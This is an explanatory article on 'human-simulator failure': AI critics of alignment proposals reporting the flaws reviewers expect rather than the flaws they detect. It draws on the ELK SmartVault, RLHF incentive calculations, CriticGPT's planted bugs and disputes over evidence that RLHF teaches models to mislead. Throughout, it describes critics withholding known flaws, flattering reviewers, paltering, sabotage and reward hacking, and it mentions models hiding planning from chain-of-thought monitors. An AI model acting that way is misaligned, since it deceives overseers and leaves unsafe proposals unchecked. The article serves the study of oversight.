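# Human-simulator failure in AI critiques of alignment proposals

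## What is a human simulator, and how could an AI critic be one?

In AI research, a critic is a model used to find and describe flaws in a piece of work. Human-simulator failure occurs when a critic reports the flaws its reviewers would expect instead of the flaws it has detected. Reviewers are the people who read, rate or act on the critique. The failure matters most for alignment proposals, which are plans, papers or arguments for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, because reviewers often cannot tell unaided whether such a proposal would work. If the critic only raises objections they would have raised themselves, they learn little from it, and they may assume that anything it didn't mention is sound.

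Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the term "human simulator" in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A human simulator is a model that answers questions with what a human would conclude from the evidence the human can see. The paper uses the example of a security system to discuss latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses internally but does not state. Few experiments have since tested human-simulator failure on alignment proposals, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other tasks, such as summarising, coding and peer review.

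### Why developers want AI critics

AI models have begun to produce alignment research faster than people can check it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. The score ran from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days. Most alignment problems lack such an objective score, and even here the best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

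Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran into the same limit in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their automated researchers produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them, so they gave part of the checking to other models. One monitor read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the code with the write-up and rejected the method if the two differed materially. Both monitors checked against definite rules, but whether a plan for controlling a future AI system would work is a much vaguer question. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that conceptual alignment research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress.

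In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call this kind of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess the safety of the next. Late in that plan, the people involved would resemble a funding body judging the results of a research grant. Meanwhile, training on human approval would concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, which are the ones where reviewers would most need a critic.

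People could also judge the process that produced the research, which Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) distinguishes from judging the output. Carlsmith expects real evaluation to mix the two, so there would still be outputs to criticise. Wrongly accepting a proposal is also worse than wrongly rejecting one. Developers can use more compute to replace a good proposal they rejected, but if they accept a bad one, they may deploy a misaligned system before anybody finds the error.

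### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained the human simulator with a story about a diamond. Its owner keeps it in the SmartVault, a building with a camera and so many sensors and actuators that only an AI system can operate them well. The core of the system is a learned model called the predictor, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and outputs a video of what the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that this second model scores highly.

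Some actions lead to a good video and a bad outcome. For example, they could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The owner can see both the video and the list of actions, but the list is too complicated to follow. The predictor, however, must have taken the tampering into account, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room. In this sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, even though its only output is a video in which the diamond appears safe.

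Developers try to get at that knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output on the same network. The reporter shares the predictor's inferences about the situation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train it only on questions whose answers they know, so they use simple scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly about scenes they cannot follow.

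Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what lies at each point in space, while people think of places such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and names the place. The human simulator ignores nearly all of the predictor's picture. It works out what a person would infer from the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator answers with what the human *should* believe, while the human simulator answers with what the human *would* believe after seeing that video and those actions.

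The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple scenes. When a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The direct translator performs that mapping, while the human simulator answers using only a model of the human.

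### From the vault to research review

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction without the vault, as one between a direct translator, which faithfully reports what the model internally represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. This version applies easily to research review. The alignment proposal replaces the scene in the vault, and its text, code and results replace the video and the actions. The critic is the reporter, and its own analysis of the proposal replaces the predictor's representation of the vault. The reviewers supply the labels by rating critiques or by writing critiques for the model to learn from.

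This can go wrong even when nothing in a paper is hidden. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human. The human and the AI receive the same readings, but only the AI can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them. Similarly, a reviewer might have all ten thousand lines of an experiment's code and still be unable to find the flaw in it.

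Another of their examples is closer to research review. A model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. The two predictions differ on code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to detect. Friedl and colleagues call a model that has learned to predict the engineer's verdicts an evaluation simulator. The term is broader than "human simulator" because a program or another AI may assign the training score. A critic trained by an AI judge could learn that judge's blind spots in the same way.

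For alignment proposals, reviewers' opinions are often the only labels available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model scores a point if it prefers the one that experienced researchers preferred. Baig, Joren and Benton write that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. TASTE measures models rather than training them, and it requires only a preference, whereas a critic would have to give reasons. But a model that predicted the researchers' opinions perfectly would get full marks, even on pairs where its own analysis favoured the other proposal.

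The comparison with the vault is loose in two ways. First, the predictor's training gives reason to believe that it keeps track of the diamond, since it could not predict the video otherwise. Nothing similar guarantees that a critic has worked out what is wrong with a given paper, so someone has to show this case by case. Second, a critic chooses what to mention, so it can leave out a proposal's worst flaw without saying anything false, whereas the reporter answers a set question and has to give a false answer to conceal the theft.

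### When a bad critique counts as this failure

Christiano and colleagues say a training method has clearly failed to bring out what a model knows when the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

Understanding the question is probably the easiest condition for a critic to meet. In the report, a model meets it if it can predict how people would answer hypothetical questions that clarify the terms. For a critic, that means predicting which problems reviewers would count as flaws once someone had explained them. A vague request can still cause a misunderstanding. A model asked to "comment" on a paper might leave out a bug because it thought the task was about style. Asking for any flaw that would overturn the conclusion leaves much less room for this mistake.

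An answer can be unambiguously wrong only if it concerns a plain fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room. In research, the nearest equivalent is a defect that someone can point to, such as test data that leaked into the training data or a proof that uses a lemma outside the range where it holds. But much criticism of alignment proposals concerns debatable questions, such as whether a threat is realistic or whether a result from a small model will carry over to a large one. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements about which the researchers felt strongly confident, and they still put human agreement with the resulting labels at 77%. A critic that doesn't mention a debatable point has therefore not clearly failed. Even leaving out a clear flaw is not always a wrong answer. "I found no serious flaw" is false if the critic has found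 one, but a list of three minor flaws that omits a serious one is wrong only if the reviewers asked for the most serious flaws or for all of them.

Knowing better is the hardest condition to establish. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they consider the best sign of it to be that the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while denying that the event happened. For example, a critic might describe a dataset as clean yet correctly predict that a result would disappear if the duplicate examples were removed. The report's appendix adds that some feature of the model's computation should track the fact, and that the model should perform better because of this. A detected flaw is one that the critic's computation tracks in roughly this way, whether or not the critic reports it.

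None of this requires a critic to think in human terms. Much of the 2021 report deals with ontology mismatch, where the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones, because the mismatch makes honest translation hard to learn. The fact in question can still be straightforward. Whether code leaks its test data, for example, has a definite answer even if the critic represents the leak strangely.

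### A paper that looks trustworthy

*Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* (Jacob Pfau, 2024) gives an example constructed to meet all three conditions. An overseer has a paper, perhaps written by an automated alignment researcher, about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The paper claims to prove that a transformer cannot do the planning certain tasks require without a chain of thought, meaning written intermediate reasoning. The accompanying code gives a small transformer a planning task and some filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols that allow it extra computation. The transformer fails to learn the task.

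The overseer asks a model whether the paper is trustworthy, specifically whether people should expect future transformers to be unable to use filler tokens to scheme. This matters because if models cannot plan without writing the plan down, people who read their written reasoning have a fair chance of catching a plot. Otherwise, the written reasoning may look harmless while the planning happens elsewhere.

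In Pfau's example, the model knows that the paper's result depends on a detail of the code, the positional encoding, which gives a transformer the order of its tokens. With a better encoding, the planning task becomes tractable. The model also knows that human reviewers would overlook this, so the human simulator answers that the paper is trustworthy. The overseer wanted the model to say that nobody should rely on the paper and to give the change to the positional encoding that shows why.

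The question is explicit, and anyone who thought of the change could make it and run the code. But Pfau stipulates that the critic has the relevant knowledge. His example is hypothetical, so it shows what the failure would look like but is not evidence that it happens. He thinks it realistic because language models have seen so many papers, codebases and peer reviews. From these, a future model could learn what reviewers' criticisms look like and which papers earn high marks. It could also learn which research holds up later, and so when good reviews don't match lasting results. The same training data would therefore equip a model to act as either the direct translator or the human simulator. Pfau adds that a critic that starts out from human reviews would hardly ever try mentioning the positional encoding, so even a reward for persuading the overseer might not reveal the flaw. He proposes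 searching for altered versions of the paper that would expose it.

### Omitted flaws and added flaws

Pfau's overseer wanted a verdict, but critics more often return a list of flaws, which can be wrong in what it includes or what it omits. Suppose a proposal for catching models that lie uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained on a thousand true and false statements. The critic may or may not detect a given flaw in this plan, and the flaw may or may not be expected. An expected flaw is one that the reviewers would think of or readily accept, even if it isn't real.

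| | Reviewers expect it | Reviewers do not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic detects it | The authors tested the probe on only one family of models. Both kinds of critic report this. | The false statements all lack a final full stop, so the probe may be reading punctuation. The direct translator reports this and the human simulator omits it. |
| Critic does not detect it | A thousand statements are too few. The critic's own analysis finds no such problem, because the probe's accuracy levelled off at four hundred. The direct translator leaves this out and the human simulator adds it. | Some statements about medieval history carry the wrong label. Neither kind of critic reports this. |

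Let D be the set of flaws that the critic detects and E the set that the reviewers expect. The direct translator reports D, and the human simulator reports E. They differ only in that the human simulator omits the flaws in D \ E, which the critic detects but reviewers don't expect, and adds the flaws in E \ D, which reviewers expect but the critic hasn't detected. If D and E are the same for a proposal, reviewers can't tell the two critics apart by reading the critique.

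Omissions are the more dangerous sign. Reviewers can check an added flaw because the critique states it in terms they understand. For example, they can plot the probe's accuracy against the number of statements and see that a thousand were enough. When the critique leaves out a flaw, such as the one involving full stops, nothing prompts them to look for it. An added flaw may also turn out to be real, since reviewers are often right, and then reporting it does no harm even though the critic had not found it.

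A critic could also report only the overlap of D and E, the detected flaws that reviewers would readily accept. It would still leave out the punctuation, but because it would have detected every flaw it reported, reviewers who looked for made-up objections as a warning sign would find none.

### Incapacity, sabotage and flattery

A critic that does not notice the wrong labels on the medieval history statements has made an ordinary mistake. To the reviewers, this looks exactly like the omission of a flaw that the critic did detect, since both leave the critique silent. Friedl and colleagues offer definitions that separate the two. For a question about some fact Y, the answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. The answer is honest if y is the value that the model itself considers most probable, so that for every possible value y′

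Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o),

where Pr stands for probability according to the model's own beliefs and o for what the model observes. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable in light of what the evaluator observes. By these definitions, a critic that overlooks the wrong labels and calls the data accurate is honest but untruthful. A critic that has registered the missing full stops and calls the data sound is neither honest nor truthful. More capability would help in the case of the history labels, because a better critic might spot them. It would do less for a human simulator, which could use the extra capability to predict its reviewers more exactly.

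Bowkis and colleagues also treat deliberate sabotage as a separate problem. A sabotaging model withholds flaws to pursue a goal of its own, whereas a human simulator needs only to have learned the answers that its training rewarded.

Flattery, which the research literature calls sycophancy, is easy to confuse with human simulation. Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum, the model had to output whether the answer was correct, and training rewarded agreement even when the user was wrong. This kind of sycophancy depends on the user stating a belief, but a human simulator doesn't need one. It predicts what the reviewers would conclude from the proposal, including conclusions they have not yet drawn, whatever the author hopes. The two can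 produce the same critique when authors ask a model about their own drafts, because the author is then also the reviewer and may well think highly of the work.

Human simulation differs from flattery when the reviewers expect to find fault. A critic that had learned from severe reviews might reject the probe proposal outright, citing the small sample, the single family of models and the lack of any comparison with simpler methods. Nobody would accuse it of flattery, but if it had also noticed the missing full stops and didn't mention them, it would still be a human simulator. The researchers could then answer every objection by collecting ten thousand more statements in the same way, testing three more families of models and adding the comparison, and they would resubmit a probe that still reads punctuation.

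## Does training on human critiques and ratings reward reporting what reviewers expect?

The three main ways to train a critic using human judgement are to have it imitate critiques that people wrote, reward it when reviewers rate its critiques highly, and reward it when a critique changes an overseer's verdict. All three depend on what people notice or accept, so a critic can do well without reporting what it has detected. How strongly they favour a human simulator depends on the method, and even more on whether reviewers can check the critic's claims.

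### Imitating human critiques

In imitation training, the model reads a proposal and learns to predict, word by word, a human reviewer's critique of it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reviewer's words. The loss is lowest when the model mentions each flaw exactly as often as reviewers do.

The critic's own view of the proposal matters only if it helps predict what the reviewer wrote. Suppose that 2% of reviewers would mention a certain flaw, and the critic is 90% sure that the flaw is real. If the critic mentions the flaw 2% of the time, its average loss on that choice is about 0.10, using natural logarithms. If it mentions the flaw 90% of the time, to match its own confidence, the loss rises to about 2.26. Training therefore teaches the critic not to mention a flaw that it has good reason to think is real.

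Human critiques also contain much that has little to do with a proposal's merits, such as a reviewer's favourite complaint or a habit of asking for more baselines. Christiano and colleagues point out that when a model learns to predict human answers, any arbitrariness in those answers lets the human simulator get a lower loss than an honest model.

Better demonstrations would help up to a point. If experts spent a week on each critique, a model that imitated them would report the kinds of flaw that experts can find in a week. But experts can't demonstrate how to report flaws that nobody has found. Pfau notes in *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* that supervised learning works only if developers already know which data gave the model its hidden knowledge.

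### Rewarding critiques that reviewers accept

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can go further than training on human-written critiques, because reviewers may approve of an objection they would never have thought of. The critic writes critiques, people rate them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Training then makes the critic more likely to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

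As an illustration, suppose that an accepted critique earns +1 and a rejected one earns −1. If reviewers accept a critique with probability a, its average reward is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. The critic has two flaws it could report:

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's confidence that the flaw is real | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that reviewers accept it | 20% | 80% |
| Average reward from ratings | −0.6 | +0.6 |
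| Average reward if the truth decided the score | +0.8 | −0.4 |

If a critic gets zero reward for leaving a point out, ratings favour reporting B and omitting A, while scoring by the truth would favour the opposite. The reward from ratings doesn't depend on the critic's confidence. Reviewers also can't mark a critique down for omitting A if they don't know about it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in ratings becomes a bias in behaviour. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, training reweights the responses that the original model already gives:

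π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is the learned reward, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high reward. Training makes a type of response more common exactly when, among the original model's responses, that type is positively correlated with exp(βr). Suppose the critic must report either A or B and originally reported each half the time, and the reward model has learned the average ratings. After training, the critic would report B 77% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 3.

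Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, but one cause they consider, self-agreement, applies even when the user hasn't stated or hinted at a belief. Raters may favour a response because it matches their own beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The equivalent for a critic would be researchers rating critiques of their own proposals. Using independent raters would remove the effect of researchers' attachment to their own work, but not the effect of an assumption that the whole field shares.

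The example with A and B also assumes that reviewers go by their impressions, so they are no more likely to accept A if it is real. Suppose instead that they properly check a randomly chosen share c of all critiques, and accept those that turn out to be right. The average reward is then −0.6 + 1.4c for A and 0.6 − c for B. With these numbers, reporting A becomes worthwhile once reviewers check about 43% of critiques. It earns more than reporting B above 50%, and reporting B stops being worthwhile at 60%.

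### How reviewers' mistakes favour the human simulator

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 objections as sound or unsound and get 100 wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because they always dismiss complaints about data formatting. A direct translator that judged every objection correctly would disagree with 100 labels. A human simulator could learn to dismiss the same complaints and match all 10,000, so training on these labels would favour the human simulator. Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, give it no such advantage because it can't predict them.

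If the reviewers corrected those 100 labels, the direct translator would also match all 10,000. It would then only tie with the human simulator, as in the SmartVault's simple scenes, and the result would depend on which kind of solution training tends to find when several fit the data equally well.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about reducing errors. If a model could learn honest reporting from 10,000 examples, they reasoned, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Training on a billion examples without any errors would require a rate of about one in a billion, which they thought potentially achievable with enough care. They also suggested penalizing an answer only if a person was confident that an alternative was better, so that an unusual but defensible answer would no longer count as a mistake. And if a few examples determined whether training produced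 an honest model or a human simulator, developers might be able to identify those examples and either discard them or relabel them more carefully.

These suggestions suit the SmartVault, where the questions have clear answers, better than they suit alignment proposals. The 77% human agreement with TASTE's labels may partly reflect real differences of opinion, but it is far from an error rate of one in 10,000.

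They also suggested training an AI critic to tell people how their labels might be wrong, and discarding a label if the person became unsure. They expected this to be relatively easy for a model that could predict both the truth and human judgements. But the suggestion is partly circular for developers whose goal is to train a critic, because the critic would need to raise objections that people hadn't thought of, and ordinary ratings might have discouraged it from doing so.

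### Rewarding a changed verdict

Developers could instead ask an overseer to judge a proposal before and after reading a critique, and reward the critic if the verdict changes. Pfau considers a version that rewards the model for convincing an overseer that a paper is invalid.

This removes much of the reward for telling reviewers what they already think. If the overseer already had flaw B in mind, reporting it would not change their verdict, even though they would have readily accepted it when rating critiques. Reporting flaw A might now earn more reward than reporting B, because it would sometimes change the verdict.

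The method still rewards objections that the overseer hadn't thought of but would readily accept, whether or not they are true. If objection A changes 20% of verdicts and an impressive but false objection changes 50%, the false one earns more reward. A critic rewarded only when the overseer rejects a proposal would also gain from persuading the overseer to reject sound ones. To prevent this, developers would have to know the right verdict in advance, as they do when they train a critic on planted flaws.

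### Critiques that training never tries

Even a well-designed reward can reinforce only what the model writes. Pfau's paper about transformers and planning has a problem with its positional encoding. An overseer could confirm this problem by running the code, so they would probably accept a critique that pointed it out, unlike a critique that pointed out flaw A. But a model that learned to write critiques from peer review starts with the habits of peer reviewers, so it almost never writes such a critique, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Machine learning researchers call this a hard exploration problem.

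Suppose, for illustration, that the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the positional encoding, and that training samples 100,000 critiques. There is then about a 90% chance that the right critique never appears. The idealised RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse doesn't depend on lucky samples, but at moderate strength it would still leave the right critique rare. With β = 3, a reward of +1 for the right critique and −1 for all others, its odds would rise by a factor of about 400, to roughly one in 2,500.

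Pfau adds that the opening words alone can keep a model from producing a critique. A critique might begin by asking the reader to consider some exotic positional encoding. If the model hardly ever starts a critique that way, it will rarely produce this one, however naturally the rest of the argument would follow. The model can still have the relevant knowledge, and might write code with the better encoding fairly often yet almost never describe the old encoding as a flaw.

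In the comments under his post, Pfau went further and wrote that training a model by simply asking for critiques "systematically favors human-simulation++ arguments". He seems to have meant arguments that extend what human reviewers would produce. A critic trained this way might find plenty of new objections without reaching the knowledge obscured by ontology mismatch. He worried that some of these objections would be persuasive but untrue, or barely related to the paper. He questioned whether such training would bring out what the model already knew or just make it more capable. He thought varied prompts or debates between models might help considerably but weren't aimed at this gap.

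His own remedy is to search for an altered version of the paper, x′, that changes the model's verdict to y′. The search looks for the version that maximises

log P(y′ | x′) + log P(x′ | x) − log P(x′),

where P is the probability that a language model assigns. The first term is high when the alteration changes the verdict. The other two favour versions that are easy to predict from the original paper x but hard to predict without it. In the transformer example, the search should find the same paper with a better positional encoding. The model would then have to call the altered paper untrustworthy, which contradicts its verdict on the original, or call it trustworthy, which running the new code would disprove.

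A commenter objected that this search might miss the cases that matter most, because the best way to fix an experiment is often a change that people would be very unlikely to write when revising the code, so P(x′ | x) would be tiny. Pfau replied that an alteration with an improbable start could still score well if the rest became predictable once the pattern was clear. He added that developers could also train a model to propose high-scoring alterations, though it was unclear how well this would explore.

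The commenter also doubted the search would explore better than ordinary reinforcement learning, since each attempt still yields only one real test of whether the verdict changes. Pfau accepted this point. Another objection was that the model giving verdicts and the model proposing alterations could both withhold a flaw that humans would never discover. The commenter thought every method of scalable oversight had this weakness, and Pfau was less concerned about it if the verdict model stayed fixed while the other trained. The post's only experiment had GPT-4 rewrite one author's prose in the style of another, and Pfau did not consider the results strong evidence that the method was useful.

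These objections apply to the remedy and don't refute the exploration argument. But that argument assumes that the critic goes more or less directly from reading a paper to writing something like a peer review. A critic that can run experiments first might routinely try several positional encodings. It would then only have to report that one of them changed the result, which is much less unusual for a reviewer to write.

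### Does training on approval make models more convincing but no more correct?

The experiments on this question used models that answer questions, write programs or advise people. None trained a critic of alignment proposals, so they test the incentive only by analogy.

Researchers long cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as a natural example of the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to solve programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the share of outputs they judged correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while actual correctness barely improved. They also became worse at catching errors, accepting 47.9% of incorrect programs after training, compared with 29.6% before. In one of the two story experiments, the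 share of incorrect answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

Later work has undermined a large part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story experiments had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not assess whether the answer was right.

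Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, a prompt that asked for written reasoning, and the full story for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the supposed reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and prompt, the model learned very little, although its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it may not be enough to make a model worse. They did not repeat the human ratings. They found that the programming experiment also cut about a third of the problems short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect there.

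Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer either, so withholding the story from the reward model imitates realistic supervision. One reader answered that the original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and had not mentioned these limits.

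The dispute matters for critics because reviewers of alignment proposals fall between the two designs. Like the corrected reward model, they can see the whole proposal, but they may be unable to tell whether an objection to it is right. The corrected experiment shows that training on approval can make a model much more accurate when the judge has the relevant information, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge can't use that information.

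More recently, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found related effects by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the highest possible rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). Paltering is the closest of these to human-simulator failure, since a critic could mislead reviewers by listing several real but minor flaws and leaving out a serious one. However, the comparison measured misleading language, not whether the model's conclusions became less accurate.

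According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a deployed update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led production models to mislead people, but they distinguish this from training on paid annotators' ratings. A company could train a critic either way, using feedback from researchers who click "thumbs up" on comments about their own drafts or ratings from reviewers hired to judge critiques of other people's proposals.

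Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that optimizing for approval can make a model either more or less likely to agree with a user's false belief. The researchers took factual questions, added hints of a user's false belief, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several new responses to these questions and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples led to more agreement with false beliefs. On the remaining questions, larger samples led to more corrections.

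If critics behave similarly, training on reviewers' ratings would teach them to report some unexpected flaws and suppress others. For example, training might improve a critic's reports of coding errors while making it less likely to question an assumption that most reviewers share. A developer who looked only at an average score could miss this.

### When reviewers can check a critique

The incentive to simulate reviewers is weak when they can easily check whether a critique is right. Many objections to research are easy to check. Reviewers can search the training data for test examples, see whether a lemma covers the case a proof uses it for, or rerun an experiment with a different setting. If they do so reliably, their ratings will depend mainly on whether an objection is true, even when it differs from what they expected.

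A few decisive checks may also outweigh many vague impressions, because in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose there are ten comparisons between an expected critique and an unexpected one. In nine, 60% of raters prefer the expected critique. In the tenth, 99% prefer the unexpected one because someone has confirmed it by running the code. A reward model fitted to these preferences would give the unexpected critiques a slightly higher average reward, since the average log-odds favour them by about 0.1.

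Reviewers who can check an answer may still check it only superficially. The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could write and run their own tests, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. One program from the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing the full set. The model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

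Developers could make objections easier to check by asking the critic to supply a test with each one, such as a code change that would reverse a result. This would suit Pfau's positional encoding well, but not a doubt about whether an oversight plan will still work on a much more capable model that nobody has built yet. If developers rewarded only objections that came with a test, the critic would learn to leave out such doubts, however confident it was in them. If they also rewarded untested objections, those rewards would again depend on what the reviewers found plausible.

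## Would training on flaws with known answers remove the incentive?

Reviewers' opinions matter less in training if somebody already knows what is wrong with the work. Developers can arrange this by planting an error and rewarding the critic for finding it. They could also give reviewers AI assistants, let another model answer the critic, or run an experiment and reward the critic according to the result. All four remedies reduce a critic's incentive to tell reviewers only what they expect, but the critic can still leave out flaws that nobody would plant, look for or test for.

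### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The contractor who had inserted the bug then ranked their own explanation alongside three model-written critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

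A contractor who planted a bug knows it is there and can tell at once whether a critique mentions it. A critic that reports only what a typical reviewer would notice is therefore rated below one that finds the bug. Contractors also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they could refer to a known bug. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the code containing planted bugs, those critics did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself.

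Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own bugs. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many.

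Knowing about one bug doesn't settle whether a critic's other complaints are true. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or invented one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + k × number of passages criticised,

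where a larger k favours longer critiques. This let them choose a point on the trade-off, but they did not know which point would be best for the people using the critiques. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

An invented bug may be a mistake by the critic, so it isn't always a sign of human simulation. But the reward still came from a contractor's overall ranking, so a false complaint could be rewarded if it sounded plausible and the contractor couldn't rule it out.

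### A critic that finds only what people could plant

Christiano and colleagues considered a similar strategy for the SmartVault. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers consider numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observers gives the same wrong answer and loses reward.

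Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, one who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It does as well in training as an honest reporter because people created every example of tampering in the training data. But it fails to report an attack that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to humans, even if the predictor used that fact in its prediction.

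The corresponding critic would find every flaw that a human could have planted, and no others. This would still be a big improvement on a critic that simulates ordinary reviewers. A researcher could easily plant the punctuation flaw in the probe proposal by deleting the full stops from the false statements, and could plant the flaw in Pfau's example by swapping a worse positional encoding into a working experiment. The critic would miss only flaws that depend on something it had learned and people had not. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any case that would defeat a strategy, so their counterexample doesn't show how common such flaws are.

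CriticGPT shows a milder version of this narrowing. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught it to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Before they added the search for longer critiques, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. They thought this was partly because it had become more cautious and partly because it had received less training. The result shows that a critic can learn which kinds of flaw its trainers tend to plant, but it is not a confirmed case of human-simulator failure, because they didn't establish that CriticGPT had detected the errors it left out.

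Planting flaws in alignment proposals adds a further difficulty, because nobody can be sure that the original proposal was sound. Suppose a critic earns +1 for the planted flaw and −1 for any other objection. Even if it is 90% sure that the original also had a serious flaw, it loses a point by saying so. Without that penalty, the critic can add every complaint it can think of. Reviewers could judge the extra objections, but then the reward would depend on their opinions again.

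### Larger supplies of planted flaws

Later projects have used models to plant the flaws. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of a small language model against each other. One changed a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, tried to catch it. To confirm that the new step was wrong, another model tried repeatedly to finish the solution from each version, and the pair counted only if it succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic received +1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a wrong one. Half of its training examples were correct steps, so it couldn't score well by calling every step wrong. Its accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with human-labelled errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

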